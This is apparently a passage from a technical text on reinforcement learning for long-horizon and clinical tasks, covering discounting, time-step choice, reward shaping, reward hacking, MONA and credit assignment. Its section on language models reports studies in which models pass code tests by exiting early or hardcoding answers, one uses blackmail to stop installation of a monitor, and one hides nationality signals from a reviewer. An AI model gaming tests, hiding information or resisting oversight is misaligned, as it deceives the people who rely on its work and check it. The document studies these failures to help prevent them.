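The discount factor γ sets the horizon without a sharp cut-off. The effective horizon is the total weight of all future rewards, 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps, and rewards in the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight.

Rewards more than a few effective horizons away have almost no weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, so a reward of 10,000 then counts for less than a reward of 1 now. Training will therefore hardly discourage a treatment that causes a serious complication that late, even if the reward function penalizes the complication heavily.

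The effective horizon is a number of steps, so its length in hours depends on the time step. With γ = 0.99 and a step of four hours, it is 400 hours. If a team cuts the step to one hour and leaves γ alone, the horizon shrinks to 100 hours. The policy acts more often but has become more short-sighted. To keep the horizon at 400 hours, γ must satisfy 1/(1 − γ) = 400, which gives 0.9975. More generally,

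new γ = old γ^(new step / old step)

and 0.99^(1/4) is also about 0.9975.

One way to avoid the mistake is to state the discount per unit of time. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) gives the example of a robot that acts every 30 milliseconds with a discount of 0.5 per second, which sounds extreme but is about 0.98 per step. Rewards may need converting too. If a patient earns 1 point at every step with normal glucose, halving the step doubles the points for the same day, so the reward should be proportional to the length of the step. A single reward for survival doesn't need converting.

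*Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) trained a controller for a simulated rotating detonation engine, fixing the horizon at 10 units of physical time and calculating γ from the step length. The paper reports that this trained better policies than using the same γ for every step length. In *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025), however, a fixed discount per decision worked better than discounting by elapsed time. Hours could pass between passengers at night, and discounting by elapsed time then reduced the value of the next state to almost nothing, which made learning unstable.

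A longer horizon also makes learning harder. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) describes a task on which TD3, a standard algorithm, failed once γ went above 0.99. When a program plans with a model estimated from limited data, a shorter horizon can produce a better long-run policy. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes this result to Jiang and colleagues, who found that intermediate values of γ worked best and that the best value rose as the model became more accurate. With a lower γ, fewer policies can be optimal, so the program is less likely to choose one that merely fits the model's errors. Sparse rewards, however, favour a longer horizon. In the simulations of *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger discount factors did better as rewards became rarer.

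It therefore makes sense to treat the γ used in training as a setting to tune, and to judge every resulting policy over the same period, long enough to include the consequences that matter. If a team also shortens the horizon in evaluation, it will not see the later consequences that the policy neglects.

### Choosing the time step

A long time step delays the response to sudden changes and can hide the order of events. *The Impact of Time Series Length and Discretization on Longitudinal Causal Estimation* (2020) reports simulations in which estimates of a treatment's effect became increasingly biased once the step was longer than the delay before the treatment acted. A four-hour step is therefore hard to justify for a drug that works within 30 minutes.

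Very short steps cause different problems. A wrong insulin rate can do serious harm over four hours but makes almost no difference over one minute. As *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) explains, the difference in value between actions shrinks in proportion to the step's length, so a learner has to detect a smaller effect. The learner also has to divide the credit for an outcome among more actions. In medical records, short steps leave more gaps. If a laboratory test takes place every six hours, most one-hour steps have no result.

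Lengthening the time step can also reduce performance. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026), one controller largely kept its performance when the time between decisions increased from 32 to 128 milliseconds, but the others deteriorated more.

### When binning reverses cause and effect

Doctors act at irregular intervals. They may change a dose minutes after a bad reading and then leave it alone for hours. Researchers often divide patient records into equal time steps and average the values within each step, which is called binning.

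Suppose a patient's glucose is 7 at 06:00, 14 at 09:00, 8 at 11:00 and 7 at 14:00. A nurse increases the insulin at 09:14 because of the reading of 14. If the record is divided into four-hour bins starting at 04:00, it can take two forms, and neither matches what happened.

| Treatment of time | Glucose before the insulin | Glucose after it |
|---|---|---|
| Actual times | 14 | 8 |
| State and action from the same bin | 11 | 7 |
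| State from the bin before the action | 7 | 11 |

If the state and the action come from the same bin, the state is the average of 14 and 8. The 8 was measured almost two hours after the insulin went up, so the state used to explain the action includes a measurement taken after it. A policy trained this way relies on information it will not have when it must act. Frost and colleagues cite *Off by a beat*, a 2026 paper by Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo about timing errors in sepsis research, for this danger and the recommended correction, which is to take the state from the preceding bin.

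The correction removes the later measurement but can cause a different error. In the last row of the table, the nurse appears to have given more insulin to a patient with normal glucose and made the glucose rise, because the reading that prompted the increase is now treated as part of its outcome.

Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin. They looked for pairs in which a high glucose reading led to more insulin or a low reading led to less. Binning reversed the apparent order in over 70% of the pairs, and wider bins reversed more. This happened because staff usually reacted quickly, after a median of 14 minutes for high glucose and 8 minutes for low. Two events 14 minutes apart have about a 77% chance of falling in the same one-hour bin and a 94% chance of falling in the same four-hour bin.

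Averaging measurements over wide time windows can make a helpful action look harmful. In *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, Schulam and Saria (2018) simulated a system in which actions were more likely after low measurements. They averaged the measurements over windows of different lengths and estimated the action's effect for each length. The estimate had the wrong sign for the two widest windows. The bias disappeared when the actions did not depend on earlier measurements, and a model that kept the exact times estimated the effect correctly.

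### A simulated trial of binning

Frost and colleagues then tested what binning does to a learned policy. They used a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies before human trials of insulin control. They used 18 of the 30 virtual patients for training, 6 to choose when to stop training and 6 for the final test. The policy set the insulin rate, and the time until its next decision varied at random between 10 minutes and two hours. Each episode lasted 48 hours unless glucose reached an extreme level first.

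To simulate a competent but imperfect doctor, the researchers used a partly trained reinforcement learning policy to generate 10 million transitions. They prepared this data in four ways: with the original decision times, as separate decisions every 10 minutes, in two-hour bins and in four-hour bins. They trained policies on each version with behaviour cloning and two offline reinforcement learning methods, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, and repeated each combination 50 times.

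With the original times, both reinforcement learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated doctor. With four-hour bins, every method did worse than the simulated doctor, and returns were up to 60% lower than with the original times. With two-hour bins, the results were in between, but no method outperformed the simulated doctor.

The 10-minute version used no averaging, but implicit Q-learning was the only method that improved on the doctor with it, and the improvement was modest. This version split a two-hour infusion into 12 separate decisions, so the policy was trained on the assumption that the dose could be adjusted frequently. Frost and colleagues suspect that the split also gives errors more opportunities to compound.

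Researchers with only the binned records would not have noticed the failure. Frost and colleagues estimated each policy's return with fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model on past records to predict that return. For policies trained on binned data, the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times better than the returns the policies achieved in the simulator. Each policy and its evaluation shared the same errors because both came from the distorted records. With the original times, the estimates for the two reinforcement learning methods were reasonably accurate.

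The trial has several limits. The simulator provides few measurements, so binning may lose a larger share of the useful information than it would in a hospital. The times between decisions were random, whereas real doctors return sooner to patients who are getting worse. Frost and colleagues also tested only model-free methods, which learn without building a model of the patient.

The effective horizon also differed between versions. The discount factor was 0.99 per 10 minutes with the original times, which gives a horizon of about 17 hours, but 0.99 per bin with binned data, which gives 400 hours with four-hour bins. This difference probably does not explain the poor results, because the final test did not discount rewards and so was closer to the longer horizon. Still, the experiment did not separate the effect of binning from that of discounting.

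Few medical studies would reveal such a failure. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026 and found that only three had tested a policy in a prospective human trial, which follows patients forward from the start of treatment. Two more used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on past records. The human trials covered brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, glucose control in type 2 diabetes and a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery.

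Of the 50 studies, 43 resampled their data into regular steps, and only one explicitly modelled irregular decision times. Two of the three human trials used policies learned from resampled data, but the review contains little evidence about how such policies usually perform in patients.

### Comparing step sizes on patient records

Most studies of reinforcement learning for sepsis use four-hour steps, largely because an influential 2018 paper did. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and 0 otherwise, and the clinicians scored 94.09.

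They tested every policy on all four versions of the data, so that no policy was judged only on records with its own step size. Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps were the most consistent overall when training used a fixed estimate of the clinicians' behaviour. On one-hour test data, for example, the two-hour policy scored 96.26 and the eight-hour policy 93.33. The four-hour policy scored higher, at 97.58, but that score was based on a far smaller effective sample. On four-hour test data, all four policies scored between 94.37 and 94.92. The pattern changed when a neural network instead learned the clinicians' behaviour during training.

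These results are a reason to try shorter steps, but they don't establish that shorter steps save lives. The margins of error overlap, and none of the policies was used to treat patients. The study included only stays of at least eight hours, so it provides little evidence about patients who deteriorated faster. Sun and Tang also trained with γ = 0.99 at every step size, so the effective horizon grew with the step, from 100 hours to 800. At the start of an 80-hour stay, survival had a weight of about 0.45 with one-hour steps and 0.9 with eight-hour steps.

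Shorter steps also made the policies harder to evaluate. Weighted importance sampling multiplies together one ratio per decision, so with more decisions a few patients can dominate the estimate. The test set had roughly 2,750 stays. For policies trained and tested with eight-hour steps, using the fixed estimate of clinicians' behaviour, the result was about as reliable as one from 306 equally weighted stays. With one-hour steps, it was about as reliable as one from 48.

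### Checks before relying on the result

A timeline of a few real episodes can reveal many of these errors before training. For each decision, it should show when staff took each measurement, when the result became available and when the treatment started. A blood sample taken at 09:00 with a result at 10:30 cannot inform a decision at 09:15. A program can then run the same checks on the whole dataset and count how often the state contains information that arrived after the decision, or how often the reading that prompted an action is recorded as that action's outcome.

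The timeline may also show that doctors relied on something missing from the state. Another test is to add earlier measurements and see whether they improve predictions of the next state or reward. If they do, the state lacks useful history, but it may still lack information that nobody recorded even if they don't.

The team should also train policies with shorter and longer time steps, adjusting γ to keep the horizon the same in hours. Other settings may need adjusting too. In *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization* (2023), a standard algorithm worked with its usual settings but failed to learn when only the time between actions changed. If policies with different time steps recommend different treatments for the same patient at the same moment, the team needs to find out why before trusting any of them.

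Finally, the evaluation should use the original timing even if training did not. A semi-Markov decision process allows this because the time between decisions can vary. If the next decision comes after a time Δt, the process multiplies the value of the next state by γ^Δt instead of γ, and discounts the rewards collected in between according to when they occurred. Where a simulator exists, it should reproduce the irregular delays that will occur in use. A policy that outperforms the doctors on binned records but not under these conditions is not ready for a trial on patients.

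## Choosing a reward and checking what it encourages

The outcome that matters in a long task often comes late. Doctors may make 18 treatment decisions for a patient with sepsis in three days, and a reward for survival gives the learner only one number to judge them all by. Designers therefore often add proxy rewards, which stand in for the real goal, such as early points for a healthy blood pressure. These speed up learning, but training increases the total reward however it is earned, so a policy may collect the early points in ways that don't help the patient.

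In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in choosing a reward for sepsis treatment. A reward for survival alone is the same for a patient who recovers fully and one who leaves hospital with severe complications. Rewards that researchers build from intermediate measurements are very sensitive to design choices and often lead to inconsistent policies.

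### A bonus for repairs

Suppose the owner of the workshop wants to encourage prompt repairs and adds a bonus of 19 for each one completed. The bonus looks harmless because a repair still costs 20, so no single repair makes a profit. A worn machine is now worth W = −1 + γG, and with γ = 0.9 the Bellman equations become

always push: G = 10 + 0.45G + 0.45(−1 + 0.9G) = 9.55 + 0.855G, so G ≈ 65.9
always ease: G = 7 + 0.81G + 0.09(−1 + 0.9G) = 6.91 + 0.891G, so G ≈ 63.4

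With the bonus, pushing scores higher than easing, although its true value without the bonus is still 6.9, against 47.7 for easing. The bonus cancels most of the repair bill in the score, so the extra wear lowers the score by less than the 3 that pushing adds each week. A program that learns this task well will therefore wear the machine out as often as it can.

With a bonus of b, pushing scores (1 + 0.45b)/0.145 and easing scores (5.2 + 0.09b)/0.109. The two are equal when b is about 17.9. A smaller bonus raises both scores but leaves easing ahead. An owner who didn't know how quickly the machine wears out could not calculate this limit, and so could not tell that a bonus of 19 favors pushing while one of 17 still favors easing.

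This is reward hacking, in which the policy gets a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates the answer highly. In multi-step reward hacking, the high return requires at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. The workshop is a multi-step case, because a repair alone loses 1 and pushing is a bad policy without the bonus that follows. Someone who checked each step separately would find nothing wrong.

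### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that cannot change which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a rough guess at how promising the state is. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

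F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. This total depends only on the starting state, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that if the starting state varies, the shift is the average potential of the starting states.

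In the workshop, let the potential be 20 for a good machine and 0 for a worn one. A repair then adds 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18 to the reward. The move from good to worn subtracts 20, and each week that the machine stays good subtracts 2, because 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2. The program can gain 18 from a repair only after losing 20 when the machine wore out. An ordinary repair bonus of 18, with no matching loss, would be just large enough to make pushing the better policy.

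| Reward | Always push | Always ease |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings and repair costs | 6.9 | 47.7 |
| The same, plus 19 for each repair | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| The same, plus shaping with a potential of 20 for a good machine | −13.1 | 27.7 |

Shaping lowers both values by 20 and leaves the gap between them at 40.8.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. They suggested basing potentials on the distance to the goal or on the subgoals reached so far.

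The ideal potential is the true value v∗. In the workshop, v∗ is about 47.7 for a good machine and 22.9 for a worn one. With these potentials, the expected reward for one week is 0 for easing and −5.9 for pushing, so one step shows which action is better. A designer who knew v∗ would not need to train anything, but a rough guess can still speed up learning. A bad guess may slow it down without changing the ranking.

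If episodes end, the guarantee holds only when every final state has a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. Suppose a maze has a dead end right beside the exit, and the designer bases the potential on distance to the exit. If the dead end's potential isn't set to zero, a run that ends there keeps the points for getting close.

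The basic theorem also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training. The same paper cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds if the potential changes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when such guarantees hold in modern training, where programs often reuse old experience and rescale rewards. If a program stores a shaping reward based on an old potential and combines it with later ones based on a new potential, the terms may no longer cancel.

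Shaping also preserves any fault in the original reward. If the workshop's reward leaves out injuries to operators, a potential will help the program find the same dangerous policy sooner.

### The boat that never finished

A well-known case of reward hacking comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy trained to maximise the score, on the assumption that the score would reflect success in the race. The policy found a lagoon where the boat could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the policy scored 20% higher on average than human players.

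*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. If the potential were based on progress around the course, a boat that went in a circle would return to its starting potential, so its gains and losses would cancel. The game would still need a reward for finishing, because shaping only guides a policy towards a goal already in the reward.

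Other examples show mistakes in the goal itself. In one task, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. Having people judge the results does not always help. When human evaluators rewarded a simulated hand for grasping an object, the policy learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to grasp it.

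Krakovna and colleagues argue that accurate rewards become more important as learning algorithms improve. A weak algorithm may miss a complicated loophole in the reward and learn something close to the intended behaviour, while a stronger one finds the loophole.

### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁ be a policy's value under the true reward and J₂ its value under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

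J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching policies can improve the score on the proxy while making the real outcome worse, as happens in the workshop with a bonus of 19 when the policy changes from easing to pushing.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, a set of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is never worse for the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values those two more. Equal rewards for all three rooms also work if the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if they are 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two together, while the proxy favours the pair. So a small change in what the owner wants can make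 the same proxy hackable.

In the general case, where policies may choose actions at random with any probabilities, two rewards are always hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums use different weights, some change in those frequencies will nearly always raise one sum and lower the other.

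This result shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues also showed that, for any finite set of policies, some proxies differ from the true reward and are still safe to maximise. For evidence about training, they cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some cases, both rewards rose at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

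### Reward hacking in language models

Developers train language models to write programs by running automatic tests on the code and giving a reward when it passes. A model can often pass without solving the problem, for example by making the program exit before the tests run or by writing the expected answers into the code.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks with loopholes like these. They then gave it new problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. On one set of problems, the model cheated 3% of the time before training and 38% afterwards.

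They also tried to prevent this by first training versions of the model to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations. These versions still learned to cheat on coding tasks. Devoting about a quarter of each later training step to questions about the rules, with a reward for following them, did not help. But on short writing tasks, which were unlike the coding tasks, these versions cheated about half as often as the model without this preparation. The rules had some lasting effect, but not on the behaviour that the reward directly encouraged.

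Jose and Stastny (2026) found in *Shallow Beliefs* that a model that learns to cheat on tests can start to misbehave in other ways. They trained a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. They also put the model in situations unrelated to coding. In one, it could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would monitor it, and in another it could frame a colleague. Misbehaviour increased at about the time the model learned to cheat, and did not increase in training runs where it never learned to.

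When the training instructions stated that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still cheated, but it misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. This suggests that the spread of misbehavior depends on how the model interprets the cheating in context, not just on the cheating itself. However, Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such instructions in other models.

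Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same protection in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. As intended, the model's answers to questions became more favourable to reward hacking. But after learning to cheat, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents. Its combined misbehaviour score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. The model's stated opinions were therefore a poor guide to how later training would change its behaviour.

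Khursheed and colleagues found that cheating spread much less. After training on loopholes, their models took harmful actions only slightly more often in a test of workplace behaviour, and extreme misbehaviour stayed near zero. The two studies used different models, training tasks and tests, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Their results don't justify assuming either that cheating always spreads or that it always stays within the task.

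More training on the same reward is unlikely to solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in simple grid worlds designed to study safety and found that reinforcement learning did not correct the models' failures, which is expected when the reward is at fault.

### Replacing the learner's foresight with an overseer's

MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, is a way to prevent multi-step reward hacking even when nobody can recognise it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow, so training can find any sequence of steps that leads to a high total. MONA gives each action credit only for its own immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful the action will be later:

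ordinary reinforcement learning: choose a to maximise r(s, a) + γ × expected v(s′)
MONA: choose a to maximise r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here A is the overseer's approval. The overseer can be a person, a formula or another model, but it must not base its approval on what actually happened after the action.

In the workshop, short-sighted training without approval would lead to pushing. Suppose a foreman who understands wear rates each action by the position it is likely to leave the machine in, counting only real earnings and costs. If these ratings are exactly right, easing gets 40.7 and pushing 31.8. Adding the week's earnings of 7 for easing and 10 for pushing brings the totals to 47.7 and 41.8, so the program learns to ease. The repair bonus doesn't affect this choice, because it arrives in a later step and MONA gives the earlier action no credit for it. The foreman's ratings can also be quite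 inaccurate, since the program learns to ease whenever easing is rated more than 3 above pushing.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that perfect approval leads to the best possible policy. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from the next state, the resulting policy performs at least as well as the expert. MONA can therefore improve on the expert, unlike imitation.

#### The test-writing and camera experiments

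In the first experiment, a language model from Google's Gemini family received a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. The first model then wrote a program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed.

Ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then to write a program that passed them without solving the problem. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the reward was lower and the programs did better on the separate tests. Both methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the reward for passing the tests could influence how the model wrote them.

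The camera experiment used a small grid on which a program was meant to push one box into a hole. Each box pushed in earned 1 point, and each step subtracted 0.01. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so a program that first blocked the camera with one box could push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the exact rates from the data released with the original study. Programs trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera to score twice in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Programs trained with MONA never blocked the camera to score twice (0.0%) and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases.

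These results used approval calculated from a policy already known to behave well, which a real project would not have. Heath replaced it with approval from a model trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best version never blocked the camera but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original, so the result doesn't show that learned approval must perform this badly. It does show that a policy may avoid reward hacking simply because it has learned very little.

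#### Costs and remaining failures

A policy trained with MONA will usually get a lower measured reward, and part of that loss may reflect worse performance on the intended task. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a policy trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. MONA is worth using when the reward is unreliable and a bad strategy could do serious harm, but not in Go, where the rules define winning exactly.

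The protection also depends on how the overseer forms its judgement. In a third experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers generated synthetic data in which nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to signal nationality indirectly, by describing the same finances more or less favourably. MONA prevented this when the approval came from a model that read the rewritten text. The model signalled nationality again when the approval came from having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result.

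The same would happen in the workshop if the foreman based the ratings on past scores that included the repair bonus. If the machine had always been pushed before, pushing would total 65.9 and easing 65.6.

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In the test-writing task, the model could still write a program that listed the expected answers. A policy can also learn to make its actions look better to the overseer than they are. MONA removes the reward for setting up a multi-step hack, but one could still occur because its first step may happen to look good for other reasons.

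In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems because they expected developers to be able to detect reward hacking and correct the reward. Detection has not always been easy since. Khursheed and colleagues used three language models to look for cheating in their coding experiments. On one of the two problem sets, all three caught a smaller share of the cheating by models that had been taught the rules than by the model that had not.

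### Checking a reward before and during training

The most direct check is to measure the real goal separately during training and never use that measurement as a reward. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) does this for programming tasks. A test system with known loopholes supplies the reward, and a strict one audits the same programs. If the pass rate rises on the first and stalls or falls on the second, the model is learning to exploit the loopholes. In the workshop, the separate measure would be profit without the bonus. Switching from easing to pushing raises the score by only 2.5, which might look like the last small gain of a successful training run, but it lowers the true value by 40.8.

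The separate measure must be something the policy cannot influence, such as tests written by someone else. It also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a team trains a hundred policies and keeps the one that does best on the measure, the team has started to optimise that measure too and needs a new one for the final judgement.

When the real outcome is hard to measure, people's overall judgements can help. Tan and colleagues had a language model read sepsis patients' discharge summaries and rate the course of each illness from 1 to 5. They then trained a reward function so that the better-rated of two patients would usually have the higher total reward, R. Under the standard formula for such comparisons, the probability that patient i did better than patient j is

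exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)]

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 point gives about 73%. In past records, the resulting policy was associated with faster recovery from shock and more days without organ support, and with mortality similar to that of policies trained on outcomes alone. But the ratings are also a proxy and partly reflect how ill each patient was on arrival, so a team that trains on them needs a different measure to check the policy.

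Averages don't show how a policy gets its reward, so someone should also read or watch individual runs, starting with the highest-scoring ones. A few seconds of video were enough to see that the boat was not racing. The loan model's hidden messages were much harder to notice, because each rewritten application looked reasonable. Farquhar and colleagues exposed them by changing only the nationality on each application and measuring how the decisions changed. The same method works for other information a policy is not supposed to use.

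A check that successfully detects cheating can also be used as a penalty during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* tested such penalties, among other methods, on a small model that could overwrite its own tests. The best methods performed about as well as training without the loophole. But a penalty discourages only what the detector catches, and a policy may learn to avoid detection instead of stopping. At least one check should therefore stay out of training. If some harm is unacceptable at any level of reward, a constraint may be safer than a penalty.

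The team can find some loopholes before training by asking, for each part of the reward, how a policy could collect the most points if the real goal didn't matter. A policy that maximized only repair bonuses would wear the machine out, and one that maximized only the height of the block's bottom face would turn the block over. Anything a policy can undo and then repeat for more reward deserves particular attention. The team can write a few such policies by hand, run them in the simulator and compare their scores with that of a sensible policy. In the workshop, this would take two lines of arithmetic. If a bad policy scores higher than the sensible one, the reward needs to change before training starts.

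## Training a policy when outcomes arrive late

Once a team has chosen a reward, the training algorithm has to determine which of many actions earned it. Delay makes this credit assignment harder because many other actions come between an action and its outcome. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that when chance also affects the outcome, it is hard to tell a lucky outcome from the result of a good decision.

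### Waiting for the outcome or updating at every step

Monte Carlo learning waits until the episode ends, then moves the estimated value of each visited state towards the return G that followed:

v(s) ← v(s) + α[G − v(s)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update goes. Temporal-difference learning updates after every step, using the reward r and the estimated value of the next state:

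δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s)
v(s) ← v(s) + αδ

The temporal-difference error δ is positive when a step turns out better than the current estimates predicted.

Suppose a program walks through a corridor of ten states from start to finish and receives a reward of 1 only on leaving the last state. Rewards aren't discounted, so every state's true value is 1. All estimates start at 0, and the step size α is 0.5. In the first episode, a one-step temporal-difference update changes only the tenth state's estimate, because every earlier state leads to one whose estimate is still 0. The changes reach one state further back in each episode, so the first state's estimate doesn't change until the tenth. A Monte Carlo update changes all ten estimates in the first episode.

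| Episodes completed | First state, Monte Carlo | First state, one-step temporal difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.998 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 19 | 1.000 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 1.000 | 0.98 |

Replaying each stored episode from end to start would carry a little of the reward back to the first step in one pass, but most of the delay would remain.

Temporal-difference learning has an advantage when outcomes are noisy. Suppose each step in the corridor also adds a reward of +1 or −1, decided by a coin toss. The return from the first state then has a standard deviation of √10 ≈ 3.2, and Monte Carlo learning needs about 1,000 episodes to reduce the standard error of its average to 0.1. The one-step target includes only one coin toss, so its standard deviation is 1 for any given estimate v(s′) of the next state's value. But the target is biased if v(s′) is wrong, and the error spreads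 to earlier states.

Long delays worsen both the bias in temporal-difference learning and the noise in Monte Carlo learning. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct its bias can grow exponentially with the number of delay steps. In Monte Carlo learning, a delayed reward makes the estimates for some states noisier, and the number of these states can also grow exponentially.

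### Between the two

A k-step return adds up k actual rewards and then uses the estimated value of the state reached:

r(t) + γr(t+1) + … + γᵏ⁻¹r(t+k−1) + γᵏv(s(t+k))

With k = 5, the reward in the corridor reaches the first state in the second episode. A larger k reduces the bias and increases the noise.

A program can average the k-step returns for all k instead of choosing one, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ for each extra step. The average equals the one-step return when λ = 0 and the full Monte Carlo return when λ = 1. In the corridor, λ = 0.9 gives the full return a weight of 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 at the first state, so that state gets 39% of a Monte Carlo update in the first episode.

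A value of λ that suits ten steps may be far too low for a thousand. With λ = 0.95 and 1,000 steps, the full return's weight at the first step is about 10⁻²², so the policy learns about early actions almost entirely from estimates. One remedy is to set λ = 1 − 1/(cH), where H is the number of steps and c is a constant. The full return's weight at the first step is then about e^(−1/c) for any long episode. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) calculates this weight as 14% for c = 0.5 and 51% for c = 1.5.

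### The policy gradient

Values are one way to improve a policy. Another is to adjust the policy directly so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable numbers, τ for a complete run and R(τ) for its total reward. The expected total reward is

J(θ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ)

with the sum over all possible runs. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so the gradient, which is the direction of steepest increase, is

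∇J = Σ ∇P(τ) R(τ)

Since ∇P = P ∇log P, this equals

∇J = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇log P(τ)]

which is an average over runs, so a program can estimate it by running the policy. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the environment's responses. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on θ. That leaves

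∇J = E[R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

The program can therefore improve the policy without knowing any transition probabilities. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so each action's term needs only G(t), the return that followed it.

This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. In the workshop, suppose the policy is equally likely to push or ease this week and always eases afterwards. Pushing now is worth 41.8 and easing 47.7. Let θ be the log-odds of pushing, so ∇log π is 0.5 when the policy pushes and −0.5 when it eases. Each run that pushes contributes 0.5 × 41.8 = 20.9 to the estimate, and each run that eases contributes −0.5 × 47.7 = −23.85. The true average is about −1.5, which correctly makes pushing less likely. But if three out of four runs happen to push, the estimate is +9.7, which makes pushing more likely.

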